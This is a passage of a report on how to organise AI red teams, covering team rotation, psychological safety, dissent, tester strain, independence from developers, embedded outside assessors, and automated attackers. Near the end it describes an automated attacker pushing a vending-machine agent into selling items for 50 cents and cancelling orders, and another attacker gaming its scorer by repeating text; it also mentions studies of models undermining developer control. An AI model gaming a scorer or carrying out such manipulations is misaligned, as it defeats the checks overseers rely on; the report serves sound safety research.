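The second day's plan should depend on what the team learned on the first. *Event Characteristics and Team Adaptation in Extreme Contexts*, a study of an Antarctic summer campaign, reviews evidence that teams do better in extreme conditions when they can change how they work. In one earlier study, teams that learned when to coordinate openly and when to rely on unspoken understanding coped better with sudden increases in complexity. This is weak evidence about testing a chatbot, where conditions change slowly and nobody is in danger.

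A stronger reason to move people is that testers tend to run out of new failures to find in one place, as in the bug bounty programmes. Suppose a tester who has spent a day on refunds has a 5% chance of finding another failure on the second day, while a colleague new to refunds has a 20% chance. If the colleague spends a quarter of the day learning how refunds work, that chance might fall to 15%, which is still three times the first tester's. The gain would disappear if the newcomer couldn't recognise a wrong answer, so the immigration adviser should probably stay with visas, or at least read the transcripts of whoever takes over.

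The organiser also has to decide which areas deserve more time. An area where the team found twenty failures may need little more testing if all twenty were variants of one problem that the developer can now fix. An area where each of the last few sessions revealed a new kind of failure probably deserves another day. If the team found no failures in an area, having a different person test it for a few hours would help show whether the assistant is safe there or the first tester was weak.

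These arguments lead to a prediction that an organiser could test. Teams would work for the same number of hours on a system with planted failures, some in areas on the organiser's list and some outside it. At random, each team would get one of four plans:

- fixed areas throughout;
- free search throughout;
- fixed areas, then free search;
- fixed areas, then a twenty-minute debrief, then free search.

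Teams with fixed areas should find the most listed failures, and teams that search freely should find the most unlisted ones. If the list is good but incomplete, the two plans that combine fixed areas with free search should have the highest total coverage, and the one with a debrief should do better than the one without. The prediction about the debrief is an inference from ordinary work teams, while the others follow mainly from the arithmetic of searching. These predictions would be wrong if teams with fixed areas found just as many unlisted failures as the others, or if the debrief led everyone to search the same place on the second day.

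If the true effect of the debrief is 0.54, researchers would need about 55 teams on each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With four people per team, that makes 880 people, well under half the number who took part at DEF CON in 2023.

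## Whether team members speak up, disagree and endure the work

A debrief only reveals what people are willing to say. If a red teamer at the travel company saw the assistant do something strange but worried about looking foolish, the organiser may never hear of it. Other members may doubt the team's plan and keep quiet, or avoid testing an area because the material upsets them.

### Why better-led hospital units had more recorded errors

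In the 1990s the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared eight units in two teaching hospitals, expecting those with good leaders to make fewer medication errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which summarises the 1996 study, error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. But the rates were higher in units whose staff thought well of their nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74).

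Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error data, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, this ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

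How errors were detected also fits the explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that chart reviews also found. But with only eight units, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Edmondson acknowledged that her data couldn't separate errors made from errors detected.

The number of failures that a red team reports is hard to interpret for the same reason:

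failures reported = failures triggered × share recognised × share of recognised failures reported

Suppose two teams test the same system for a day.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures triggered | 30 | 20 |
| Failures recognised | 20 | 14 |
| Failures reported | 10 | 13 |

An organiser who saw only the reports would think team B was better at searching, and might replace team A's members when they mainly needed encouragement to report what they had seen. They may have kept quiet because they doubted that an output counted as a failure, couldn't reproduce it, or didn't want colleagues to read what they had typed to get it. Reports can also mislead in hospitals, where a unit that is open about its errors can look careless.

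Organisers of AI red teams can find out why failures go unreported more easily than hospitals can, because software can record every conversation. Someone outside the team can count the failures in a sample of transcripts and check which ones the team reported. The organiser can then show testers the unreported failures in private and ask whether they had noticed them. Not everyone will answer honestly, and the outside reader will miss some failures, but this would give a rough idea of whether a team has trouble recognising failures or reporting them.

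In *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe studied 78 nursing units and used reported medication errors as their outcome. A unit with few reports could have made few errors or had a habit of not mentioning them, and it is hard to tell which without a separate record of errors.

### How researchers measure psychological safety

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) later used the term psychological safety for this kind of climate, in which people expect no punishment for speaking up. A close-knit team can lack it, because friends may be reluctant to contradict each other. Psychological safety also differs from trust, since it concerns whether you expect other people to give you the benefit of the doubt, while trust concerns whether you give it to them.

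Researchers usually measure psychological safety with a questionnaire of seven statements, such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". They average the members' answers, but the average describes the team only if its members broadly agree. In Edmondson's study, about 39% of the variation in answers was between teams rather than within them, compared with 3% for a question about personal motivation. Strangers who have spent two hours together on a red team may not have a shared view yet, so an organiser should check that their answers broadly agree before using the average.

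Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Two or three managers who received each team's work rated the team separately. When members rated both, psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with learning behaviour, which included asking for feedback, discussing errors and experimenting. The correlation fell to 0.60 when the managers rated learning behaviour. Psychological safety correlated at 0.47 with the managers' ratings of performance. Even the managers' ratings may partly reflect a general impression, since their scores for learning and performance correlated at 0.81.

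Interviews showed what the questionnaire was measuring. Members of a team that stained furniture believed that colleagues who pointed out drips in their work wanted to improve the product, not to put them down. In a product development team, people were unwilling to question the goal management had set because they feared getting into trouble. A red team with the same fear might spend a week testing a list of harms without telling the organiser that the list was wrong.

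### Where feeling safe seems to help

In a meta-analysis titled *Psychological Safety*, Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. In a second meta-analysis, *When feeling safe isn't enough*, Sanner and Bunderson (2015) argued that safety should matter more when the work requires learning. They used occupational databases to score jobs on complexity, creativity and sensemaking (working out what an unclear situation means), then split the studies at the typical score for all occupations. Psych Safety's *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough* reports the results, which cover 51 studies of 3,687 teams. The table shows correlations with psychological safety. The last two columns give ranges because each of the three job features has its own estimate.

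| Outcome | Frazier and colleagues, groups | Sanner and Bunderson, all studies | More demanding work | Less demanding work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Performance | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.27 |

An open search for unknown failures resembles the more demanding work because it is complex and creative, and testers often have to work out what a strange answer means. In such work, a team in the top half for psychological safety has about a 62% chance of being in the top half for performance. Paid sessions in which people make small changes to a template probably resemble the less demanding work. Both predictions are inferences from ordinary work teams. The studies compared also differed in other ways, so something besides the task could explain the gap.

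It isn't clear that psychological safety matters more for team learning than confidence does. In Edmondson's study, once psychological safety was taken into account, a team's belief in its own ability did little to help predict members' own ratings of learning. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Team Learning Pathway* (Marlow and Lacerenza), which combined 198 samples with 15,536 teams, found that motivational states, such as confidence in the team, had the strongest link with learning, followed by states such as psychological safety. A red team that feels safe but thinks its target is unbreakable may not try very hard.

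### What surveys can't establish

In studies of individuals, Frazier and colleagues found that psychological safety had a correlation of 0.40 with subjective measures of performance, such as a supervisor's rating, but only 0.07 with objective ones. At 0.07, a person in the top half for psychological safety has only about a 52% chance of being in the top half for performance. The meta-analysis found no clear gap of this kind in studies of groups, so the low figure may not apply to teams. But a count of the distinct failures a red team finds is closer to an objective measure than to a supervisor's rating, so an organiser shouldn't assume that the higher figures apply to red teams.

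Some of the published correlations are probably inflated. Only 13% of those Frazier and colleagues collected used different sources for the two measures, and people who are happy at work may rate everything highly, including their team's climate and its results. Published studies of individuals also reported a much higher correlation with performance (0.54) than unpublished ones (0.19), perhaps because weak results are harder to publish.

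As with other team surveys, success may have caused the good feeling, or a good leader may both recruit better testers and treat them kindly. Measuring climate before results helps show which came first. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes a study that surveyed 54 Belgian nursing teams and examined their error reports six months later. But that design can't rule out a lasting difference between teams, such as better leadership, and the number of errors reported also depends on willingness to report them.

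Psychological safety may not always be good for a red team. Frazier and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Pearsall and Ellis in which psychologically safe teams were more likely to cheat if their members judged actions mainly by consequences. In a contest scored by the number of successes, red teamers who feel comfortable with each other might more readily agree to submit trivial variants of one failure. This is a guess, but it is a reason to check the quality of reports as well as their number.

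Evidence about how to make people speak up is also weaker than it looks. Good relations with a leader correlated at 0.44 with psychological safety in groups when the same people rated both, but at only 0.15 when different people did. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* reports a staff survey with about 6,000 usable answers to most questions. Staff estimates of how often people reported events correlated at 0.38 with feedback about errors, compared with 0.12 for a belief that errors would not lead to punishment. An organiser who promises not to blame anyone should probably also tell red teamers what happened to each report. This evidence has the usual weakness of a single survey, but the advice is easy to follow.

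### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Some groups try to guarantee disagreement by asking a member to play devil's advocate and argue against whatever the others prefer. The name comes from a Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions the office as an early example of adversarial testing.

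Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of decision-making experiments found that people did better with a critique from a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk conclude from past research that groups also perform better with either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry (debating two opposing plans) than with unchallenged expert advice. An assigned critic is therefore probably better than no critic.

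The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether a sincere critic is even better than an assigned one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which people considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant favoured a low amount and read arguments that the researchers had written in advance but attributed to other participants. Two of these supposed participants always agreed with the real one. A third either agreed too, sincerely favoured a high amount, or argued for a high amount because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere and assigned critics used identical arguments. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

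The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and graded the solutions people produced when they faced either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter stimulated better results than any of the three, including the advocate known to agree with the position.

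In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also said that one person who challenges a unanimous majority frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. A red teamer who mistakenly objects to the team's plan could therefore still make it easier for teammates to disagree.

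Every member of a red team has agreed to attack the system. This should help during the search, because nobody needs courage to criticise a chatbot when that is the task. But it could hurt when the team presents its results, because a product manager may think that red teamers would call anything dangerous. Nemeth's participants may have discounted an argument in the same way when the person making it had agreed to do so.

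The loss is probably small when a failure is easy to demonstrate. If an assistant sends a stranger's file whenever someone repeats the test, the finder's sincerity doesn't matter. Nemeth's participants had no such test, because no experiment reveals the right amount of compensation. Disputes about whether a joke is demeaning, or how much a rare failure matters, are more like the compensation case. An organiser could measure the effect by giving reviewers the same transcripts and telling half that paid red teamers found the failures and half that ordinary users did. If both groups rated severity the same, the worry about assigned critics would look misplaced.

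Red team members also need to disagree with each other, and their assignment doesn't provide for this. When everyone is looking for failures, it is awkward to say that a colleague's prized discovery is harmless, or that the whole team is searching in the wrong place. Schwenk's results suggest that asking someone to play the sceptic is better than nothing, but Nemeth's experiments suggest that finding someone with real doubts would be better. The separate severity ratings suggested earlier are an easy way to find that person, because they show who disagrees before anyone has had a chance to conform. The person with the unusual rating should then be the first to explain their rating.

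### The strain of producing harmful material

Some red teamers look for security bugs and rarely see anything upsetting, while others spend their days on child abuse, terrorism or racial hatred. Gillespie and colleagues describe how these red teamers may have to play a harasser or a trafficker, plan how that person would misuse the system, and judge the output. One red teamer proposed the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Content moderators, who review what people post on social media, also read disturbing material, but red teamers have to help create it.

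This can cause moral injury, which is distress from violating one's own moral code, even for a good purpose. Gillespie and colleagues cite research that documented it among people who do this kind of work, and that found similar psychological difficulties among red teamers, content moderators and data labelers. They also cite cases of post-traumatic stress disorder among content moderators. But moderators often do the work full-time for months or years, so their experience may be a poor guide to how a one-day event affects people.

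Gillespie and colleagues' essay contains no new data, and direct evidence was scarce when they wrote it. Zhang and colleagues wrote in the same year that few researchers, if any, had investigated red teaming itself. The South Korean study described earlier has since measured a sharp rise in distress over a single session, though its participants were attacking a prejudice against themselves.

Requests for help are a poor measure of distress, much as reports are a poor measure of errors. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event had therapists on call, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that a lack of requests for therapy doesn't show that such events are safe. People may not ask for help because they don't want to look weak, worry about their jobs, or don't recognise that they need it. Confidentiality agreements can also stop them from discussing the work with outsiders.

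Other protections include content warnings, breaks, mood checks, and the right to refuse a topic. Gillespie and colleagues consider support from people in similar roles one of the most effective protections, and note that red teamers have formed informal communities online. Members of a nominal group, who search separately, may never meet anyone else who does the work, but an organiser can still give them a place to talk afterwards. Mood checks need more care, since an employer could use them to monitor staff.

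### Whether strain affects what a team finds

Distress could cause red teamers to find fewer failures, but the evidence of distress doesn't show that it does. They might avoid the worst topics, become so used to hateful text that they stop noticing it, or leave and take their experience with them. Distress might also make them more alert to harm, or have no effect on a short exercise. The South Korean participants found the task upsetting, yet most wanted more time.

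Letting people refuse topics could reduce coverage if the organiser doesn't plan for it. Suppose six red teamers each have an independent 20% chance of finding a severe failure when they test a model on child abuse. If all six test it, there is a 74% chance that at least one finds the failure. If three decline, the chance falls to 49%. The organiser should recruit willing replacements rather than make refusal difficult, because people who feel forced to test an area may do it badly. An organiser who doesn't record refusals could mistake an area that nobody wanted to test for a safe one.

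### What an exercise could measure

The evidence suggests a fairly specific prediction: psychological safety should increase the share of recognised failures that red teamers report, but have less effect on how many they trigger. An organiser could test this with four measures:

- the seven-statement questionnaire, which members fill in privately halfway through and again at the end;
- the share of failures in the transcripts that the team reported, with a private check on which ones members had noticed;
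- the number of false alarms;
- each member's severity ratings before and after discussion.

Repeating the questionnaire is worthwhile because feelings of safety can change. Frazier and colleagues cite a study in which people's answers six weeks apart correlated at only 0.27.

A survey alone would still not show the direction of causation, so the organiser should randomly assign teams to two kinds of leader. In half the teams, the leader would describe one of their own mistakes, thank people for doubtful reports and tell them what happened to each report. The other leaders would give only the normal instructions. Readers who don't know which kind of leader each team had would judge the transcripts.

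The prediction would look wrong if the first kind of leader raised questionnaire scores but not the share of noticed failures that people reported. It would also look doubtful if reports of false alarms rose as fast as reports of real failures, because people would then be reporting more of everything. If teams with higher scores triggered more failures but reported the same share of those they noticed, psychological safety would be helping in some other way, perhaps by making people more willing to try strange ideas.

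A small exercise couldn't settle whether psychological safety is correlated with the outcome. If the true correlation is 0.29, as in the meta-analysis of groups, researchers would need about 90 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need about 1,600 if it is 0.07. With only 12 groups, as at the healthcare workshop, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so failing to find one there would be very weak evidence that none exists.

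In the same exercise, the organiser could measure strain by giving testers a short confidential questionnaire before the work, just after it and a week later. The organiser would compare changes in distress with distinct failures found per hour, the areas testers avoided and the number who dropped out. If distressed testers found as many failures as the others and covered the same areas, that would weaken support for the idea that strain makes a red team less effective, though the organiser would still have a duty to help the distressed testers.

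## Independence from the developer and authority to be heard

Once a red teamer reports a failure, other people decide what happens to it, and some of them may wish nobody had found it. Suppose someone testing the travel company's assistant asks about luggage and receives another customer's itinerary. Someone has to write up the leak, judge it serious, and pass it to a person who can get it fixed, and then someone has to test the assistant again.

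### How a reported failure gets lost

A failure can go unfixed because of a problem at any of these steps. If the leak depended on earlier messages and the write-up includes only the red teamer's last one, an engineer won't be able to reproduce it. The person who judges severity may be a product manager who has promised to launch on Monday, and so has a reason to rate the failure as minor. The report may go to the chatbot team when the fault lies in a customer database that another department runs. That department may stop the assistant from discussing luggage without closing the leak, and perhaps nobody will check.

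Small losses at each step add up. If each of the five steps keeps 90% of failures, the share that gets through all of them is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so a team that finds 20 serious failures gets about 12 fixed. If one step keeps only 45%, the number falls to about six. Bringing that step up to the level of the others would then do as much good as finding twice as many failures.

Retesting takes many attempts. If the leak appears in only one try out of 20, ten tries have a 60% chance of all being clean even if the engineers changed nothing. It takes 59 tries to bring that chance below 5%.

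A fix can also cause a new failure. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall that in 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Most observers blamed an earlier fix, which added words about diversity to users' requests so that, for example, pictures of chief executives wouldn't show only white men. A retest should therefore include requests that worked before the fix.

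No one seems to have published what share of an AI red team's serious findings the developer fixed and retested. The evidence on what makes a developer more likely to act on a finding comes from interviews, individual cases and studies of ordinary work teams.

### Contacts outside the team

Team researchers call a team's dealings with outsiders boundary spanning. In *Bridging the Boundary* (1992), Ancona and Caldwell studied 45 new-product teams in five high-technology companies and distinguished three kinds of outside contact: winning senior managers' support (ambassador), settling practical details with other departments (task coordinator), and gathering general information about markets and technology (scout). The kind of contact mattered more than its frequency. Teams that combined the first two kinds did best over time, while teams that mainly scouted did poorly.

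A red team that spends its spare hours reading about new attacks is scouting. If findings from ordinary work teams also hold for red teams, it might do better to spend some of those hours with the engineers who will have to fix what it finds. The link between this kind of contact and performance may be weaker than it looks, because managers who rate a team's performance may favour teams that have lobbied them. Marrone's 2010 review, *Team boundary spanning*, reports that outside contacts generally go with better performance but take time and can overload the members responsible for them.

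Before testing starts, a red team could at least agree with the developer on who will receive serious reports and how soon that person must reply. One member could then follow each serious failure until someone has retested it. Crowdworkers who leave after half an hour can't follow up, so the organiser would have to.

### Red teams under pressure to find less

Some red teamers say that their managers did not want them to succeed. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming for generative AI or work closely with it. One participant recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another participant's team found that it could interrupt the core functions of a weather-prediction system. Leaders were furious and told the team to stop. The defenders could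 not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's basic design.

Timing probably explains part of this. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then a serious finding can delay the launch and waste months of work, so managers have good reason to hope for minor ones. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are easier to make. This seems sensible, although early testing can't replace testing the finished product.

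Red teamers also tended to have little standing. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. In another project, the whole red team was four part-time interns. One participant said that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. A senior engineer can easily ignore an intern who says the system's design is wrong, even though the intern may well be right.

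Some organisations defined failure so narrowly that many problems could never count. One participant checked whether a social media company's bot used any of the words on their quarter of a banned list. The team discussed the assigned words and had no broader goal. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the firm aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out. Such a company may fix a failure that a regulator would notice and leave a worse one unfixed.

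Weak links to users made it harder to argue that a failure was serious. Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom they were trying to protect and got vague answers, such as teenagers or the platform's consumers. One participant did have evidence from users, a survey suggesting that older people who received false information through an AI system were unlikely to trust the technology again. Such evidence might persuade a manager who doesn't care much about a false weather alert, because it suggests the company could lose those customers.

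These interviews come from AI red teams, but they can't show how often findings get lost. The researchers found participants through social media and personal contacts, more than half had under a year's experience, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The interviews do show that hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee independence, since the two participants who described the strongest pressure were both outsourced red teamers. A contractor who hopes to be hired again may have as much reason to please the developer as an employee does.

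### Military and intelligence cases

Military red teams have met similar resistance. Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) collects cases from the armed forces, intelligence agencies and business. In one, a large 2002 US war game called Millennium Challenge, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. His forces sank much of the American fleet in a simulated surprise attack. The controllers refloated the ships and restricted what the enemy side could do, and Van Riper stepped down. The organisers argued that they had other things to test and could not end the exercise there. They had a point, but changing the rules also made it easier to overlook what the attack had revealed.

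A red team at the US Federal Aviation Administration tested airport security before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Bogdan Dzakovic, who helped lead the team, told the 9/11 Commission that it regularly got through security. He also said that managers ordered the team not to write up its findings and not to retest airports with especially bad results, which would have kept it from checking whether those airports had improved.

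Zenko concludes that a red team needs a leader who wants it to exist and will act on bad news, and that the team should be close enough to the organisation to understand it but far enough away to be objective. The advice is plausible, but it rests on case histories. People write books about ignored warnings that came before disasters and soon forget the ones that turned out to be wrong. So the cases can't show how often leaders should have listened, or whether red teams with more authority prevent more disasters.

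### Access and freedom to report

An in-house red teamer can test unreleased versions, read internal documents and ask engineers about recent changes. An outsider usually can't, but doesn't depend on the developer for promotion. OpenAI gives a related reason for using outside assessors, saying they help protect the company from merely confirming what it already believes.

Access to the developer's information can also narrow red teamers' search for faults. One of Ren and colleagues' participants said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults from that angle, which leads them into the defenders' traps and makes them less creative. An organiser could withhold this information from some red teamers at first and share it later.

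Suppose an insider has a 30% chance of finding a particular failure, and an outsider has a 15% chance. If the insider finds it, the report has a 50% chance of leading to a fix, because managers can bury it. If the outsider finds it, the chance is 90%.

| | Finds the failure | Report leads to a fix | Overall chance of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Outsider | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |
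| Insider's access, outsider's freedom | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Outsider's access, insider's freedom | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |

An outsider who works inside the company could end up in either of the last two rows, depending on the terms of the arrangement. The numbers are invented, and outsiders don't always have the better chance of getting a failure fixed. They may have trouble persuading engineers they have never met, or report a failure the company already knows about.

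Public exercises offer plenty of freedom but little access or authority. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, argue that such events let the public test only systems that developers have already built. They also want red teams to examine the organisation behind a system, as red teams often do in other fields, and developers to account for what they do with public findings. They write partly as participants, since one of the two organisations behind the study helped host the 2023 DEF CON event. But their main point doesn't depend on how many failures are found, because finding more may change very little if nobody has to respond to public reports.

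### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two large developers began letting outside assessors work on their premises. Much of this work is auditing, which is broader than red teaming, but some of it involves trying to make models misbehave. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

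In November OpenAI announced arrangements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms for Apollo.

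| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Limits on publishing | Some redactions | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say | Redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |
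| What the assessor can disclose | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and other limits affected its conclusions | What access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed |

Redaction mainly limits what the public learns. The developer still sees the whole report, so it can fix a failure that the assessor isn't allowed to publish. But publicity is one of the few ways an outsider can put pressure on a developer that would rather do nothing. Transluce has another way, since it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there. If Transluce found a serious failure in an internal-only model, the committee, which has authority over the company, would hear of it, though the public might never.

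In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies including Anthropic, reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. The contrast between the reports doesn't show that Anthropic has become more secretive, because the later assessment concerned the speed of its research, an unusually sensitive subject.

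An assessor can also check whether a developer has acted on criticism. After reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) updated its review to account for changes it expected the company to make, and promised to update it again if the published report contained other changes that affected its opinion. This resembles a retest, though of a document rather than a model.

Critics say OpenAI's terms give assessors too little access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no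 standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Employees may know where a failure is likely to be, so conversations with them matter. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours but gives it some control over which tips become public, although Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. According to NPR, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. This requirement may deter employees who want to raise a concern quietly.

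The limits may already be affecting the results. In December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the study. Researchers at Nightingale said this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If that happens, Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work will be especially valuable, because readers could otherwise mistake an inconclusive study for a reassuring one.

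Goodfire's arrangement looks the least independent, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. But findings that go straight to the people who train the models may be more likely to lead to fixes than findings in a public report, even if the arrangement does little to inform the public.

A developer could test how much a red team's authority matters by randomly splitting a set of moderately serious findings into two halves. One half would go only to the product team, and the other would also go to a board committee. After 90 days, someone outside the company would measure the share of failures in each half that no longer occurred. If the shares were about the same, the extra authority would seem to matter less than Zenko's cases suggest. Very serious failures should go to everyone who can help and stay out of the experiment.

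### The dismissals at OpenAI

Freedom to report also depends on what employees expect to happen to them if they report a problem. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), news of the dismissals broke on 1 October, the three published an open letter on 8 October, and the company defended its decision the next day.

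Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident involving its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

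In their letter, the researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Research on psychological safety makes this a reasonable worry. But the case doesn't show that OpenAI's employees now report fewer failures, because nobody has published how many concerns employees raised before and after the dismissals. The researchers no longer work there and are a party to the dispute, and the company has an interest in saying that nothing has changed.

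Even a clear fall in reports would be hard to interpret, because the dismissals came a few months after the security incident and a few weeks before the assessors arrived. Any of these events could have changed what employees reported and to whom. The effect may also depend on which account employees believe. Those who accept the company's may just take more care with confidential documents, while those who accept the researchers' may avoid outside evaluators.

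Better evidence would need counts of reported failures from several months before and after the dismissals, both at OpenAI and at a similar company with no such dismissals. It would also need a way to tell whether few reports meant few failures or a reluctance to report them. For example, outsiders could read a sample of test transcripts and count the failures that nobody had reported. If the share of failures that went unreported rose at OpenAI and stayed level at the other company, the researchers' fear would have much stronger support.

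## When AI systems do part of the red team's work

The travel company could now leave much of its testing to software, which can make thousands of attempts overnight. Someone would still have to tell the software what counts as a failure and decide what to do about the results. If people spend less time making attempts, the best size and mix of the team may change.

### What software does and what people still do

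An automated attacker works in a loop. A language model writes an attempt, the system under test responds, and a second model or a fixed rule scores the response. The attacker then uses the score to write a better attempt. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI trained for this job. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for making other models fail, and rewarded those models for resisting the attacks and finishing their original task. Early versions trained against a single model often settled on one class of attack, much as human contestants reuse what works. Training against many models made the attacks more varied.

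People still chose the goals. In one test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The researchers asked it to get the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three after practising in a simulation. But none of these goals tested whether the agent would mislead a customer with a nut allergy. Goals also need careful wording, because in the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, changing only how instructions were phrased changed how often AI attackers succeeded.

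Software also scores most of the attempts, but an attacker can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), one automated attacker raised its score by repeating some text many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. The automatic check also failed sometimes in a contest they held for human red teamers, and human judges ruled on appeals. These attacks had definite goals, such as making an agent send an email. An automatic scorer is likely to do worse when people disagree about what is harmful, as with stereotypes.

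### Whether machines find more than people

The contest run by Nasr and colleagues had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and an automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is very uneven, though, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had one run of at most 800 queries.

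Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the software. The gap between 75% and the software's 69% is about two scenarios, so it is weak evidence that even the best participant outperformed the software. The researchers also describe people as more efficient, because the best participant needed as few as 50 queries. But that seems to leave out the queries of everyone who failed, and 300 people making 50 queries each would make 15,000 in total.

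The search would probably have done better with several fresh starts. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and results varied a lot from run to run. If every run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97% of scenarios. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others. Still, an organiser whose software is stuck should probably restart it instead of letting it continue, for much the same reason that bug bounty programmes benefit from new people.

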